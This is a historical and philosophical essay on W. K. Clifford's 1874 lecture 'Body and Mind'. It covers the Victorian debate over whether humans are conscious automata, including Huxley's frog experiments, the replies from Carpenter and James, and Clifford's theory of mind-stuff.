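# W. K. Clifford's "Body and Mind" (1874) and the debate over conscious automata

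## Huxley's conscious automata and the occasion of Clifford's lecture

"Body and Mind" is a lecture on how consciousness relates to the brain, which the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford gave in London on 1 November 1874. Clifford argued that the human body is an automaton, and that the mind runs beside it without interfering. In the text reprinted in *Body and Mind With Other Essays*, an automaton is a thing that goes by itself once it is wound up, as the body is by food, whereas a puppet needs somebody to push it or pull its strings. Ten weeks earlier, the biologist T. H. Huxley had made a similar claim in Belfast. He used the phrase "conscious automata" for creatures that feel but whose movements all come from their bodily mechanism. On both accounts, someone who snatches a hand from a hot stove feels pain, but the pain plays no part in moving the hand. The two papers started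 a dispute over whether consciousness does anything at all.

Clifford was twenty-nine when he gave the lecture, and he died in 1879 at thirty-three. He was professor of applied mathematics and mechanics at University College London and had been a fellow of Trinity College, Cambridge. Mathematicians still use the algebras named after him.

Huxley lectured in Belfast's Ulster Hall in August 1874, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Spectator, a London weekly, dated the lecture to Tuesday 25 August; another newspaper report, *Lecture by Professor Huxley on the Brute Creation*, gives the 24th. The *Fortnightly Review* printed a modified and longer version in November, which an unsigned writer criticised in The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Animal Automata* on 7 November. Clifford had already lectured to the Sunday Lecture Society on 1 November,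 according to the catalogue entry for his pamphlet, *Body and mind*. His text appeared in the December *Fortnightly*, and a writer in The Spectator attacked it on 5 December.

Clifford praised Huxley's Belfast lecture and based his sketch of the nervous system on five propositions from it, quoting each in turn and adding his own illustrations.

### Descartes and the unfeeling animal

Huxley had drawn those propositions from René Descartes, whom he wanted to restore to his place among the great physiologists. Huxley's *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874) credits Descartes with locating sensation and thought in the brain, with the idea that nerves set muscles moving, and with the idea of reflex action. A reflex is a movement that occurs when a nerve signal turns back to the muscles without deliberation. Descartes' example was blinking when a friend swings a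 hand at your eyes in jest. You know he will not hit you, and you may even be trying to keep your eyes open, but they shut anyway, so your will cannot be what shuts them.

Descartes based his claim about animals on what people do without thinking. People digest, walk and even sing without attending to it, and a man who falls throws out his hands to save his head before he has reasoned about anything. Descartes concluded that the body must contain machinery sufficient for such movements. He argued that animal behaviour resembles only the actions we perform without the help of our minds. If light reflected from a wolf can set a sheep running by mechanism alone, a mind would add nothing to the explanation, so we have no reason to suppose the sheep has one. Nicolas Malebranche, a follower of Descartes, concluded that animals eat without pleasure and cry without pain.

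Huxley thought that nobody could positively refute Descartes' view that animals are unconscious machines, and that later experiments had made it easier to defend. But he rejected it because he did not believe that anything as complex as consciousness could have first appeared suddenly in human beings. In a child, or in someone waking from a faint, consciousness emerges gradually. Other vertebrates have a less developed form of the part of the brain on which human consciousness seems to depend. Huxley concluded that they probably feel, though less intensely than we do. He also argued, on practical grounds, that if we are going to be wrong about the pain of domestic animals, it is better to err on the side of sparing them.

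Huxley agreed with Descartes that animals are machines, but he thought they could feel. He also denied that the human mind can direct the body, and this second change caused far more trouble. Descartes had held that the human soul could steer the "animal spirits", a fine fluid he supposed to run through the nerves, towards one muscle or another.

### Three frogs and a sergeant

Huxley's evidence begins with what happens when an accident severs a man's spinal cord in the middle of the back. The man cannot feel his feet being burned or cut, and he cannot move his legs by trying, but they draw up as vigorously as before when his soles are tickled. Huxley inferred that human consciousness depends on the front part of the brain, and that a length of cord severed from it feels nothing. He admitted that he could not prove this. If someone insisted that the severed cord had a consciousness of its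 own but no way of making it known, there would be "no means of driving him from his position by logic". Huxley replied with a lawyers' maxim that what does not appear should be treated as though it did not exist.

The first frog has the same injury as the man. If an experimenter puts a little acetic acid on its side, below the cut, the frog lifts the foot on that side and rubs the acid off. If the experimenter holds that leg still, the frog eventually brings the other leg across its body and rubs with that. Huxley said that an uninjured frog with the power of reasoning could hardly do anything more purposive. Yet he claimed "most complete assurance" that this frog has no consciousness, and he based that assurance entirely on the case of the injured man.

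A second frog has lost the front two-thirds of its brain. It sits still until something touches it, but in water it swims as well as an intact frog. A third frog has lost only the foremost part of its brain, the cerebral hemispheres. It may live for months or years, and it swallows food placed in its mouth, but it will starve rather than feed itself. If it sits on a person's hand and the hand turns slowly, the frog shifts its forepaws to the edge, climbs as the surface tilts, balances on the rim, and ends up on the back of the hand. It seems blind, yet if a book stands between it and the light and its hind parts are irritated, it jumps to one side of the book. The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz devised these last experiments, and Huxley had repeated them with the same results. Huxley took them to show how delicately the nervous machinery can adjust movement without consciousness, and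 suggested that machinery able to do so much in a frog might well do everything.

Huxley took his human parallel from a case that the French physician E. Mesnet had published that July. A bullet had fractured the left parietal bone of a sergeant, whom Mesnet called F., at the battle of Bazeilles in the Franco-Prussian War. Four years later F. was a capable hospital attendant, but every two to four weeks he entered an abnormal state that lasted fifteen to thirty hours. In that state he walked, ate, smoked and dressed himself, but he showed no sign of pain when Mesnet stuck pins into him, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once, when somebody put his cane in his hand, he went through the motions of loading a rifle, lay down in the grass and aimed as if at an enemy.

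Another time F. sat down to write to his general, recommending himself for a medal. After a line or two, Mesnet pulled away the top sheet. F. looked slightly surprised and carried on writing on the next one. Mesnet kept removing sheets until the one in front of F. held only his signature. F. then read the letter over from this otherwise blank page, his lips moving, and wrote corrections where the missing words would have been.

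Huxley said that nobody could prove whether F. was conscious in these periods, but he thought the frog went a long way towards justifying the assumption that F. was then an insensible machine. That is a lot to infer from the frog, since Huxley's conclusion about the frog itself rested on an analogy with a man with a broken back. Some details of F.'s behaviour could also support either view. When Mesnet swapped the ink for water, for example, F. stopped, looked at his pen, wiped it on his coat and tried again.

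The critic in The Spectator of 7 November found a gap in Huxley's argument that more experiments on frogs would not have filled. The critic argued that injuries that take away consciousness also take away spontaneity, and nobody can tell which loss causes the other. Nearly everything F. did in his fits was habit, the sort of thing healthy people do with little thought. Huxley's essay contains no example of an automaton that could begin a new course of rational action without knowing it to be rational, which the critic said he would need to make his case.

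### The same frogs, read the other way

Other physiologists looked at the same animals and concluded that the spinal cord feels. The best known was the German Eduard Pflüger. In England, George Henry Lewes held this view. He had sent a paper on the spinal cord as a centre of sensation and volition to the British Association in 1858 and, by his own account, convinced nobody there. Lewes described the disagreement in *The Physical Basis of Mind* (1877): "No one disputes the observations, only the inference".

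Lewes's best material also came from Goltz. Goltz pressed the air out of a brainless frog under water, so that it sank. A frog that he had only blinded sank too, but came up within a few minutes to breathe. The brainless frog seemed not to care, and a German friend to whom Lewes showed the experiment took this as proof that it felt nothing. Lewes told him to wait, and the frog slowly rose and breathed. In a harder version, Goltz put a blinded frog inside an upturned jar of water. It bumped against the closed top, searched restlessly, found the neck of the jar, and escaped through it to the surface. A brainless frog did the same. Lewes argued that anyone who attributes uneasiness and a search for relief to the blinded frog has no good reason to deny them to the brainless one.

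He conceded that a mechanism without feeling could still react differently to different stimuli. His case was inductive. The movements resemble ones that we know involve feeling in ourselves, and the tissue of the cord resembles that of the brain. He also accused his opponents of exploiting the ambiguity of the word "unconscious", which can mean that an animal does not feel at all or that it does not notice what it feels. An unnoticed feeling might still play a part in a reflex. Even sympathetic physiologists did not fully agree with Pflüger. Lewes reported that Moritz Schiff, in a book of 1859, accepted sensation in the cord but denied it volition.

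William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, later remarked in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that arguments from continuity work in both directions. Someone who assumes that the spinal cord has no feeling can argue that the brain's activity is just as mechanical, while someone who starts from the brain, where feeling is certain, can argue that the cord has a little feeling too. Huxley had argued in both directions in one essay. He reasoned from feeling in humans to feeling in animals, against Descartes, and from mechanism in frogs to mechanism in humans, against the view of nearly everyone else.

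The philosopher Alexander Klein re-examines these experiments in *Consciousness is Motor* (2025), a book on James. According to the summary on the New Books Network's page for *Alexander Klein, "Consciousness is Motor"*, the headless frogs led some theorists to deny that purposive action needs consciousness, and led others to extend consciousness to the whole nervous system. James did neither. He tied purpose to the ability to entertain sensations that are absent because they are still in the future, which made consciousness essential to purposive action. By that criterion, a frog that wipes acid off its skin has not yet shown any purpose, since the irritant is already present. The observations alone could not decide between Huxley and Lewes, because each needed a prior view of what counts as a sign of feeling.

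### The steam-whistle

Huxley held that changes in the brain cause states of consciousness, and he thought we have as much right to say so as to say that hammering an iron bar makes it hot. But he saw no evidence that states of consciousness cause changes in the brain. He described the consciousness of animals as a by-product of the working of their bodies, with no more power over that working than a locomotive's steam-whistle has over the engine. An animal's volition, if it has any, would indicate a physical change but not cause one. He thought the same reasoning holds for people, so that the feeling we call volition is a symbol of the brain state that actually causes the act. Philosophers later named this view epiphenomenalism.

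Huxley did not think that being an automaton ruled out freedom. A greyhound chasing a hare is free, in his sense, because nothing stops it from doing what it wants, even though it is a machine.

The frog experiments support Huxley's comparison of consciousness to a steam whistle less strongly than the image suggests. Huxley said that a frog walks, hops and swims quite as well without consciousness as with it. But his own third frog sits motionless until disturbed and starves beside its food, so it does not get on as well as a normal frog. And even if a frog could do everything without feeling, it would not follow that feeling does nothing in a frog that has it. Huxley's case rested on an absence of evidence for mental causes and some striking demonstrations of what nerves can do unaided.

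Others had reached Huxley's conclusion before him without relying on experiments with frogs. Douglas Spalding, remembered for his experiments on instinct in chicks, wrote to *The Spectator* in November 1874 to point out that he had been arguing this in print since 1871. In 1873 he had described a Mr. Brown who debates with himself how much to give to a memorial fund, then writes a cheque for five pounds. Mr. Brown is aware of his deliberations but cannot observe his nerves, so he naturally supposes that his thoughts moved his fingers. In *Nature* for 8 January 1874, more than seven months before Huxley's Belfast address, Spalding compared people who think that feeling starts our movements and intellect guides them to an observer, ignorant of steam engines, who thinks that noise starts a locomotive and smoke guides it.

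Spalding was not the first to state the doctrine either. An anonymous physiologist pointed to the English philosopher Shadworth Hodgson's *Theory of Practice* (1870) in a letter of 2 January 1875, published in The Spectator as *The Automatist Theory*. Spalding had never read the book, but he looked it up and found the doctrine "most ably stated" there. In his own letter to The Spectator, *Conscious Automatons*, he conceded that Hodgson came first, seemingly with real pleasure.

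### "The doctrine of Science"

Clifford presented most of his lecture as settled science. Near the end, he said that, as far as he knew, all competent people who had considered the subject accepted what he had been telling his audience, apart from a few individuals who dissented on particular points. He excepted his closing speculation that matter and mind are made of similar stuff, but called everything else "the doctrine of Science at the present day". That included the claim that mental and physical facts run in parallel without affecting each other, for which he had his own reasons that relied little on experiments with frogs.

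Clifford's account of the basic physiology of nerves and reflexes was well supported, but his account of automatism was not. William Carpenter, a leading physiologist, agreed that a great deal of thinking is automatic. But according to Anger's *The Victorian Automata/Automatism Schema*, he lectured in 1875 on the question "Is Man an Automaton?" and answered that the will directs the automatic part. Anger adds that the argument over Huxley's thesis lasted for the rest of the century. The writer in The Spectator of 5 December complained that Clifford had turned what was "a wild hypothesis yesterday" into tomorrow's creed for all reasonable men.

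The most damaging reply came from an ally, Spalding, in a letter of 12 December that The Spectator printed as *Human Automatism*. He said he was almost as surprised as the paper had been. He had believed for several years that people are conscious automata, but until a few months earlier he had not known that anyone else clearly believed it. He knew only a handful of men who both understood and accepted the doctrine. Most people he had tried it on thought it absurd rather than merely false. He noted that the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace had even written to *Nature* to correct readers who had understood Huxley as Huxley intended.

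## Clifford's argument that mind and body do not affect each other

Clifford started with a man who sees something and moves his hand. To explain what happens inside the man's head, he asked his audience to imagine a toy parachute made of a round sheet of paper with strings running to a red, a blue and a white cork. The paper stands for the cerebral hemispheres, the sheet of grey matter just under the skull. The red and blue corks stand for two masses of grey matter at the base of the brain, then called the optic thalami and the corpora striata. The white cork stands for the top of the spinal cord, and the strings for nerves.

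### From eye to hand

Light enters the eye and excites the retina, and a wave of excitation runs along the optic nerve to the optic ganglion, a knot on the red cork. From there the signal can take two routes. The short route crosses to the blue cork, then runs down through the white cork and along a motor nerve to the hand. The longer route, which Clifford called the loop-line, climbs from the red cork to the hemispheres. The parts of the hemispheres exchange many messages before the result comes down to the blue cork and goes on to the hand.

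Clifford thought that someone copying from a book can use the short route, while someone who has to deliberate uses the loop-line. He noticed the same difference in his own experience. If a cab comes round a corner unexpectedly, he jumps out of the way without thinking. If he sees it a little earlier, he thinks that being run over would be unpleasant, and he walks out of the way.

Clifford's experimental evidence came from the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders, who told a man to press a key when he saw a signal, and measured the delay. In another version, the signal also told the man which hand to use, so he had to choose before he could move, and Donders measured the time the choice took. Clifford also cited the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz's measurements of the speed of nerve signals, which he put at about 100 feet a second. At that speed a signal covers three feet of nerve in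 about 0.03 seconds.

These measurements show that reacting takes time and that deciding takes longer, but not which route the signal takes through the brain. The results would also be the same if the will slightly influenced the signal along the way, so they cannot settle whether the mind has any effect.

Clifford then described the mind through introspection and compared it with the brain. When two brain disturbances occur together, they become linked, so that one later brings back the other, as if ringing two house bells together tied a string between them. Two feelings that occur together become linked in the same way. A person lost in thought with his eyes shut still has faint copies of old sensations, and his brain is still active. A series of mental events runs from sensation to exertion, just as a series of bodily events runs from the eye to the hand.

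The bodily series is longer, however, and the steps at either end have no mental partner:

| Bodily step | Mental partner |
| --- | --- |
| Light excites the retina | None |
| The signal travels along the optic nerve | None |
| The signal reaches the optic ganglion | Sensation |
| The signal goes round the loop-line | Deliberation and choice |
| The brain sends a signal towards the muscles | Exertion |
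| The signal travels down the motor nerve and the muscle contracts | None |

Clifford left out the first two steps because pressure on the optic nerve behind the eye makes a person see light. He compared this to tapping a telegraph wire, where nobody at the receiving end can tell that the message did not come from the proper station. For the last step, he pointed to a man who has lost a leg and can still try to move his toes. The man is conscious of sending the order, but not of whether any movement follows. If the signal takes only the short route, a person is aware that something has happened but does not feel that he chose it.

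Clifford concluded that every fact of consciousness runs parallel to some disturbance of nerve matter, while some nervous disturbances have no parallel in consciousness. The two series could run parallel and still affect each other, so he gave two arguments that they do not, one about energy and one about meaning.

### The energy argument

Clifford followed the signal a second time, keeping track of its energy. Light passes some energy to the optic nerve, and the ganglion may add some of its stored energy. The disturbance then spreads through the hemispheres and returns, and the outgoing signal releases a much larger store of energy in the muscle. Someone who believes in an active will might suppose that the signal gains a tiny amount of new energy as it goes round the loop-line.

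Clifford admitted that he was not absolutely certain that energy is exactly conserved, but he saw no more reason to suspect an exception in the brain than anywhere else. He compared such an exception to the claim that things gain an immeasurably small amount of energy when they cross the equator, which cannot be disproved but which we have no reason to believe. Our ignorance of the far side of the moon, he added, is likewise no reason to suppose that there is a sky-blue peacock there. Since mechanical laws hold wherever anyone has tested them, he took every step between stimulus and movement to have a complete mechanical explanation. Philosophers now call this kind of claim causal closure.

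The comparison with the equator is a little unfair, because everybody has the experience of deciding to raise an arm and then raising it, and nobody has a similar experience of the equator adding energy to anything. The experience of raising an arm may mislead us, since we cannot watch our own nerves while we decide, but it gives people a reason to believe that the mind moves the body, whereas believers in the peacock have no such reason for their belief.

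The conservation of energy also supports Clifford's argument less than it seems to. The law applies to a system that nothing outside is acting on. Anyone who thinks that the mind acts on the brain from outside already denies that the brain is such a system, so citing the law against them assumes the point in dispute. Defenders of mental causation still make this reply. It leaves Clifford with his appeal to uniformity, which is a good reason to doubt that the will intervenes but does not prove that it never does.

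### The "nonsense" argument

In his energy argument, Clifford treated mental interference as a possibility for which there is no evidence. He also argued that it is not a possibility at all, because if somebody says that the will influences matter, "the statement is not untrue, but it is ...".

Clifford reasoned that the physical world consists of things anyone can observe and measure. Other people can observe a man's brain, but only he can observe his volition. His volition is therefore not part of the physical world, and anyone who describes it as a link in a chain of physical events is combining words "whose corresponding ideas will not go together".

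If this argument is sound, the evidence about energy is irrelevant to whether the will moves matter. Clifford considered the possibility that physical laws are disturbed every time somebody makes a decision. He replied that the disturbance would be another physical fact accompanying the volition and could not be the volition itself. So even if an instrument showed new energy appearing in the brain at each decision, he would not count it as the will moving matter. He would still need the energy argument to support the claim that the body is an automaton, because that claim requires the physical series to have no gaps, and no argument about the meaning of "will" can show that.

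The fact that a volition is not one of the things everybody can observe does not imply that it has no influence on them. For that conclusion, Clifford needed the further premise that only matter can influence matter, which he asserted without argument. If the premise is a discovery about the world, it depends on the same sort of evidence as the energy argument, and "the will influences matter" is false rather than meaningless. If it is a definition of "influence", it only states how Clifford intends to use the word. The Spectator similarly objected on 5 December that the premise settles the question by assumption.

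Clifford's example was *another* man's volition, which I cannot observe. I can observe my own volition, and I can also see my own hand, so the words "my decision moved my hand" connect two things that both appear in my experience. Clifford's claim that the ideas will not go together is harder to maintain in this case.

### Where Clifford and Huxley differed

Clifford argued that the will cannot move the brain because a feeling cannot be a link in a physical chain of causes. If so, a feeling cannot be the last link either, so the brain cannot produce one. Huxley, an epiphenomenalist, held that the brain does produce feelings. Clifford held that "the mental facts go along by themselves", with neither mind nor body affecting the other. Philosophers call his view parallelism.

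Clifford signalled his difference from Huxley early in the lecture. Huxley's first proposition is that a change in the brain invariably precedes a state of consciousness. Clifford added that some other change in the brain invariably accompanies that state, and called this "rather an important remark". It allowed him to pair each feeling with a simultaneous brain event instead of placing the feeling at the end of a causal chain.

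W. B. Carpenter (1875), in *On the Doctrine of Human Automatism*, noticed that Clifford had rejected causation from mind to brain and also the causation from brain to mind that Huxley accepted. He called the result Leibniz's doctrine of pre-established harmony without the theology. Leibniz had supposed that mind and body correspond without interacting because God arranged them to.

In *The Principles of Psychology*, James nevertheless called the doctrine that Huxley and Clifford publicised "identical" to Shadworth Hodgson's. He added that on this theory feelings cannot even cause one another. When joy follows good news, one nerve event has caused another, and the two feelings merely occur in that order. James credited only Hodgson with drawing this conclusion explicitly.

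A passage that James himself attributed to Clifford suggests instead that feelings do have effects, but that these effects are mental. It gives a rule for translating sentences that mix the mental and the physical, such as "a feeling of chill made a man run". Under this rule, the sentence becomes either that the nervous disturbance accompanying the feeling made him run, or that the feeling produced whatever low-level consciousness accompanies the motion of his legs. The passage then ridicules mixed explanations by imagining a railway train whose front and rear carriages are held together by the friendship between the stoker and the guard.

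Neither the chill nor the train is in the 1874 lecture. James joined them to extracts from it with a row of dots and gave no reference, so they presumably come from something else by Clifford. The lecture does contain the idea that feelings follow their own rules, by which one calls up another, but it leaves gaps in the mental series. A sudden flash of light has a bodily cause in the retina, while the sensation of the flash may have no mental predecessor. Clifford therefore needed to explain what produced that sensation if the brain did not.

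### Carpenter's directing will

One of Carpenter's examples of automatic action was a merchant who went upstairs to dress for a dinner party, started undressing, and out of habit went to bed, where his wife found him. Carpenter objected to the inference that because a machine can perform an action, the will never does. A barrel organ fitted with a keyboard plays the same tune whether the pins on the barrel or a musician's fingers lift the levers. Someone who has heard the barrel play cannot conclude that a musician never plays the organ.

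Carpenter also tried to explain how the will could act without creating energy. In his view, it distributes force that the body already has. He suggested that when we fix our attention on an idea, the will acts on the nerves that control the width of the blood vessels. More blood then flows to the part of the brain concerned with that idea, and that part becomes more active. Blushing shows that a mental state can accompany a change in blood flow, and Carpenter cited recent experiments by the physiologist David Ferrier in which vessels widened in one limited part of the brain.

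Clifford had discussed the same power of attention in his lecture. He said that a person who concentrates on one spot on the hand can draw blood there until it becomes sore, and thought this might explain the wounds of saints who meditated on the crucifixion. But he attributed the effect to the nervous system directing the blood. A change in a nerve relaxes the muscular wall of a blood vessel, which widens the vessel. Carpenter had reduced how much the will intervenes, but it still has to act on that nerve, so some physical event must occur that earlier physical events do not fully explain.

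Carpenter answered the charge of "nonsense" with a device that the chemist William Crookes had just shown to the Royal Society. Candlelight falling on small discs, black on one side and white on the other, turned a wheel in a vacuum. Carpenter said that Clifford would probably have called this nonsense too if someone had described it to him a month earlier. But everyone in the room could watch the wheel turn, so although Clifford might have disbelieved the description, he had no reason to call it meaningless. The example works better against the energy argument, because it shows that physicists had only recently met a physical effect they did not expect.

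Carpenter also argued from his own experience. He found that struggling to keep his attention on a subject tired him far more than a longer period of undistracted thought, and asked why that should be so if the will does nothing. An automatist can reply that the struggle is also a process in the brain, and may use more energy than easy thinking does.

### The fanatic's arm

Clifford had complained that belief in Providence had often "nerved the sacrilegious arm of the fanatic". The Spectator pointed out that on his own theory no belief causes anyone to act. The writer expected Clifford to answer that he was using popular language, as astronomers do when they talk about sunrise, and that he meant the brain state that accompanies the belief. In that case, the writer argued, Clifford should blame "the evil cellular tissues, the disgraceful foods, and the infamous air" that lead to beliefs, instead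 of the beliefs themselves. On Clifford's theory, one might reform a belief by reforming the brain, but could never change the brain through a belief.

This objection works better against Huxley than against Clifford. On a parallelist view, changing somebody's mind is also changing their brain, under a different description. An argument against fanaticism enters the ear as sound and alters the nerves, while in the mental series one thought leads to another. Clifford could therefore restate his complaint by saying that the belief produced a murderous resolve, and that the brain state that went with the belief moved the arm. But he has to give up the claim that the belief moved the arm, which is what most people who condemn fanaticism think they are saying.

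The Spectator also objected that volitions do influence matter in the sense that scientists of Clifford's school gave the word "influence". Those scientists meant only that one kind of event invariably comes before another, and a volition invariably comes before every action we call voluntary. The writer gave his own article as an example, since his decision to write it had rearranged some particles of ink.

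James made a related point in 1890. He quoted Charles Mercier, a writer on the nervous system, who had challenged readers to imagine the idea of a beefsteak binding two molecules together. James agreed that this is hard to imagine, but said that since Hume it has been just as hard to imagine *anything* binding them together. Physicists' laws describe how molecules move in relation to one another, but not why one event must follow another. An automatist who demands an explanation of how a thought moves a molecule should therefore also demand one of how molecules move each other.

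That is a good answer to anyone who rejects mental causes because they are mysterious. It does not answer the energy argument, which requires only that physical laws account for every movement, however mysterious those laws may be. And if a brain state accompanies every volition, it precedes the voluntary act just as reliably as the volition does, so the regular sequence that the Spectator's writer relied on cannot show which of the two moved the ink.

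### Loaded dice

Neither side could settle the question by examining the idea of causation, so James (1879), in *Are We Automata?*, looked for circumstantial evidence in the theory of evolution. Consciousness seems to have developed gradually in animals, as organs do, and organs generally develop because they are useful. If consciousness is useful, it must do something. James therefore asked what a brain might need that consciousness could provide.

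James thought that complex brains have a characteristic defect. A simple nervous system does a few things reliably. The human brain can respond to very slight differences in its surroundings, but only because it is unstable, like a raindrop that lands on a mountain ridge and may run down either side. James argued that such a brain, left to itself, is as likely to do something crazy as something sensible.

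James held that consciousness is always picking out some sensations and ideas according to its interests and suppressing others. If it could also strengthen the nerve processes that go with the ideas it picks, it would make the animal more likely to act in ways that benefit it. He found support for this in the fact that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when an action becomes habitual and no longer needs guidance.

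The weak point is the claim that an unaided brain would behave largely at random. A brain can be sensitive to small differences and still respond to them usefully if selection and experience have shaped it to do so. James half conceded this at the end of *Are We Automata?*, where he wrote that better knowledge might show that an unstable brain can still produce actions that are appropriate on average. The 1890 chapter repeats the argument about dice but omits the concession. If we grant it, the brain may already favor useful actions without help from consciousness. Intense consciousness during hesitation would then fit the automaton theory too, since Clifford expected more consciousness whenever a signal took the longer route.

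### Why burning hurts

James's other evolutionary argument, which appears in both works, has lasted better:

1. Pains mostly accompany what harms us, and pleasures what benefits us. Burning and suffocating feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good.
2. The philosopher Herbert Spencer explained this by natural selection. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and be dead in about five minutes.
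3. That explanation works only if the enjoyment makes the animal put its head under water.
4. If feelings have no effect on behaviour, an animal that loves being burned will pull away from the fire just as fast as one that hates it, and selection cannot favour either.
5. So the automaton theory leaves the match between feeling and benefit unexplained.

James knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of being drunk, but thought they involved experiences that are not vital or not universal. In a footnote to *Are We Automata?* he considered a harder case. We hardly notice our breathing until something blocks it, and then we are in agony, so the feeling seems to be only a symptom of the blockage. He replied that this need not hold for hunger, or for actions that have not yet become habits, and that feeling might have guided breathing before it became automatic.

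Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, identifies the unstated premise that if selection did not produce the match, nothing in evolution did. The philosopher Frank Jackson denied this in 1982, and William Robinson later developed the reply. Evolution produces by-products as well as adaptations. A useless trait can spread because it is genetically or developmentally tied to a useful one, and consciousness might be such a trait.

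According to Klein, James had sensible tests for by-products. James classed the extreme fear of heights as one because it varies enormously between people and does more harm than good. Our basic pains are different, since virtually everyone finds a broken limb worse than a pulled hair, and passing a gallstone worse than chapped lips. There are many kinds of pain, their ranking is stable, and their severity roughly matches the severity of the injury. Feelings are also specific to needs, so dehydration makes us want water and low sodium makes us crave salt. Biologists treat such complexity and precision as signs of direct selection. They suspected that the pecten, an elaborate structure in birds' eyes, was an adaptation before they had a good explanation of what it did.

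An epiphenomenalist can say that by-products can easily be complex when they copy something complex. A shadow reproduces the outline of a hand in detail, though nobody designed the shadow. If selection shaped the brain states that register injury, and each state produces its own feeling, then the feelings will be as varied and ordered as the states. This seems to account for much of Klein's evidence about complexity, but it does not explain why these states feel bad. A creature whose injuries felt pleasant, with the worst injuries the most pleasant, would have feelings just as varied and ordered, and if feelings do nothing, it would survive equally well.

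This difficulty is greater for Clifford's parallelism. Huxley could say that the brain produces pain according to some law not yet discovered. But on Clifford's view neither series affects the other, so nothing in either explains why burns and pain occur together. Clifford accepted that such an exact correspondence very probably has an explanation, and he suggested one.

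## Mind-stuff and the claim that there is no mind without a brain

Clifford explained the match between mind and brain by saying that they are one thing known in two ways. "What I perceive as your brain is really, in itself, your consciousness," he told his audience, and he thought the reality behind all other matter was similar in kind. This makes him a panpsychist in the broad sense of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, which covers any view on which all things have a mind or some mind-like quality.

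Clifford presented this ending as speculation, but he said that one of his two arguments for it was "not merely a speculation", and he thought the greatest minds had been approaching that argument for a long time. The word "mind-stuff" is not in the lecture. Clifford introduced it in "On the Nature of Things-in-Themselves", which *Mind* published in January 1878. Osvaldo Pessoa Jr. translated the paper's closing sections, which contain the mind-stuff doctrine, into Portuguese as *Pamprotopsiquismo* (2016).

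### No place for consciousness to begin

The bolder argument appeals to the continuity of evolution:

1. The consciousness of other animals seems to differ from ours as their brains differ from ours. More of the messages that enter a cat's eyes go to its paws without passing round the loop-line, but the cat still has some loop-line.
2. Simpler animals have less and less of it, and nobody can point to a place in the line of descent where an entirely new kind of fact could have entered.
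3. So even an amoeba has something of the same nature as our consciousness, though inconceivably simpler.
4. Living matter arose from non-living matter by continuous physical processes, so we cannot stop at living things.
5. So some mental or nearly mental fact goes with every motion of matter. It is as simple, compared with our consciousness, as the motion of one molecule is compared with the motion in a brain.

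In 1878 Clifford traced human ancestry back as far as the sea squirts, where he saw no reason to infer consciousness. But he thought it "contrary to all the natural training of our minds" to suppose a sudden break along the way. The Spectator's *Mind* (1878), a review of that issue of the journal, quoted the passage at length.

The comparison between animals had some support from the biologist George Romanes, who reported in *Mind and Motion and Monism* (1895) that the intelligence of a species generally varies with the mass of grey matter in its cerebral hemispheres. But he also described a dog that had lost the grey matter of one hemisphere. The eye on the affected side mechanically followed a moving hand, but the dog did not recognise a piece of meat in that hand, which it would have seized at once if it had seen it with the other eye. Romanes concluded that grey matter is the only seat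 of mind. His evidence therefore fits a gradual increase of mind among animals with hemispheres, but does not support the existence of mind in anything simpler.

Gradual changes can also have sudden effects. In James's example, the flame of a gas jet widens as someone turns up the gas, until the flame shoots up into a ragged streamer and begins to hiss. A nervous system might likewise grow in tiny steps and begin to feel at one of them, even if nobody can tell which.

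Clifford could answer that the flame is still burning gas, whereas a feeling is a different kind of fact from any motion. James agreed, and argued that a tiny amount of consciousness is just as much a new thing in the world as a large amount. He illustrated this with a girl in the novel *Midshipman Easy* who excused her illegitimate baby by saying that it was very small. He called some doctrine of mental atoms "an indispensable part of a thorough-going philosophy of evolution", although he went on to reject it. The argument is therefore strong for anyone who already believes that feelings are not physical. But someone who thinks that brains produce consciousness as stomachs digest food has no reason to expect a little of it in every molecule.

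### The map and the candle

Clifford's other argument is about perception. When someone looks at a square, signals from the retina disturb a set of points in the optic ganglion. These points need not be arranged in a square, but each one corresponds to a point of the object, and the connections between them correspond to the connections between the object's points. The object and its counterpart in the ganglion are both matter, although they are not alike.

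Clifford then turned to his own picture of the lecture hall. It corresponded point for point to the real hall, he said, as a map corresponds to a country or a written sentence to a spoken one. He inferred that the picture and the reality, though unlike, must be made of the same stuff. His picture consisted of mental facts so simple that he felt them only in groups, so the real hall must consist of similar facts. Matter, he said, is *homoiousion* with mind, or similar stuff put together differently. He took the word from the theological dispute over whether Christ was of the same substance as God or only of like substance.

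In 1878 Clifford turned this into a sum in proportion. He imagined seeing a man who is looking at a candle. The candle and the image of it in the man's brain are both matter. The man also has a perception of the candle, which represents something outside his mind. Clifford called that something the thing-in-itself, Kant's name for reality as it is apart from how it appears to us:

brain image : candle = perception : thing-in-itself

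Since the first pair share one kind of stuff, he concluded that the second pair do too.

This does not follow, because a correspondence of structure preserves relations but leaves open what kind of thing stands in them. A paper map corresponds to a country that is not made of paper. Clifford's own example of the two sentences has the same problem, since one consists of ink and the other of sound. In 1878 he even said that the elements of the sentences differ as much as the sentences themselves do, and that only the way of combining them is the same. If someone photocopies a map, the copy matches the original point for point, and both are paper. The original also matches the country point for point, but we cannot infer from this that the country is paper.

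According to *"Mind-Stuff" from the Historical Point of View* (1928), Clifford took matter to be purely an appearance, a kind of dream each of us has, and our own minds to be the one part of the underlying reality we know. This view suggests a better argument, which is that if physics describes only how things are arranged and how they move, perhaps the simplest guess is that the rest of reality resembles the part we know. But this generalises from a single sample, and brains are very unusual pieces of matter.

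James Ward, an English philosopher and psychologist, objected in a heading of *Naturalism and Agnosticism* (1903) that Clifford's mind-stuff is only matter-stuff over again. Clifford did give every moving molecule a piece of mind-stuff, and he held that the pieces combine as the molecules do, under laws that are counterparts of physical laws. Apart from the claim that mind-stuff is mental, nearly everything he could say about it came from physics.

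### What a stone lacks

On Clifford's 1878 account, a molecule of inorganic matter has a small piece of mind-stuff but no mind, so he did not think that stones are conscious. When molecules form the film on the underside of a jellyfish, the mind-stuff that goes with them forms the faint beginnings of sentience. A vertebrate's nervous system is accompanied by some kind of consciousness, and a living human brain by intelligence and will. Mind-stuff is simpler than a feeling, because every feeling is a compound of it, and Clifford held that a feeling can exist without belonging to anybody.

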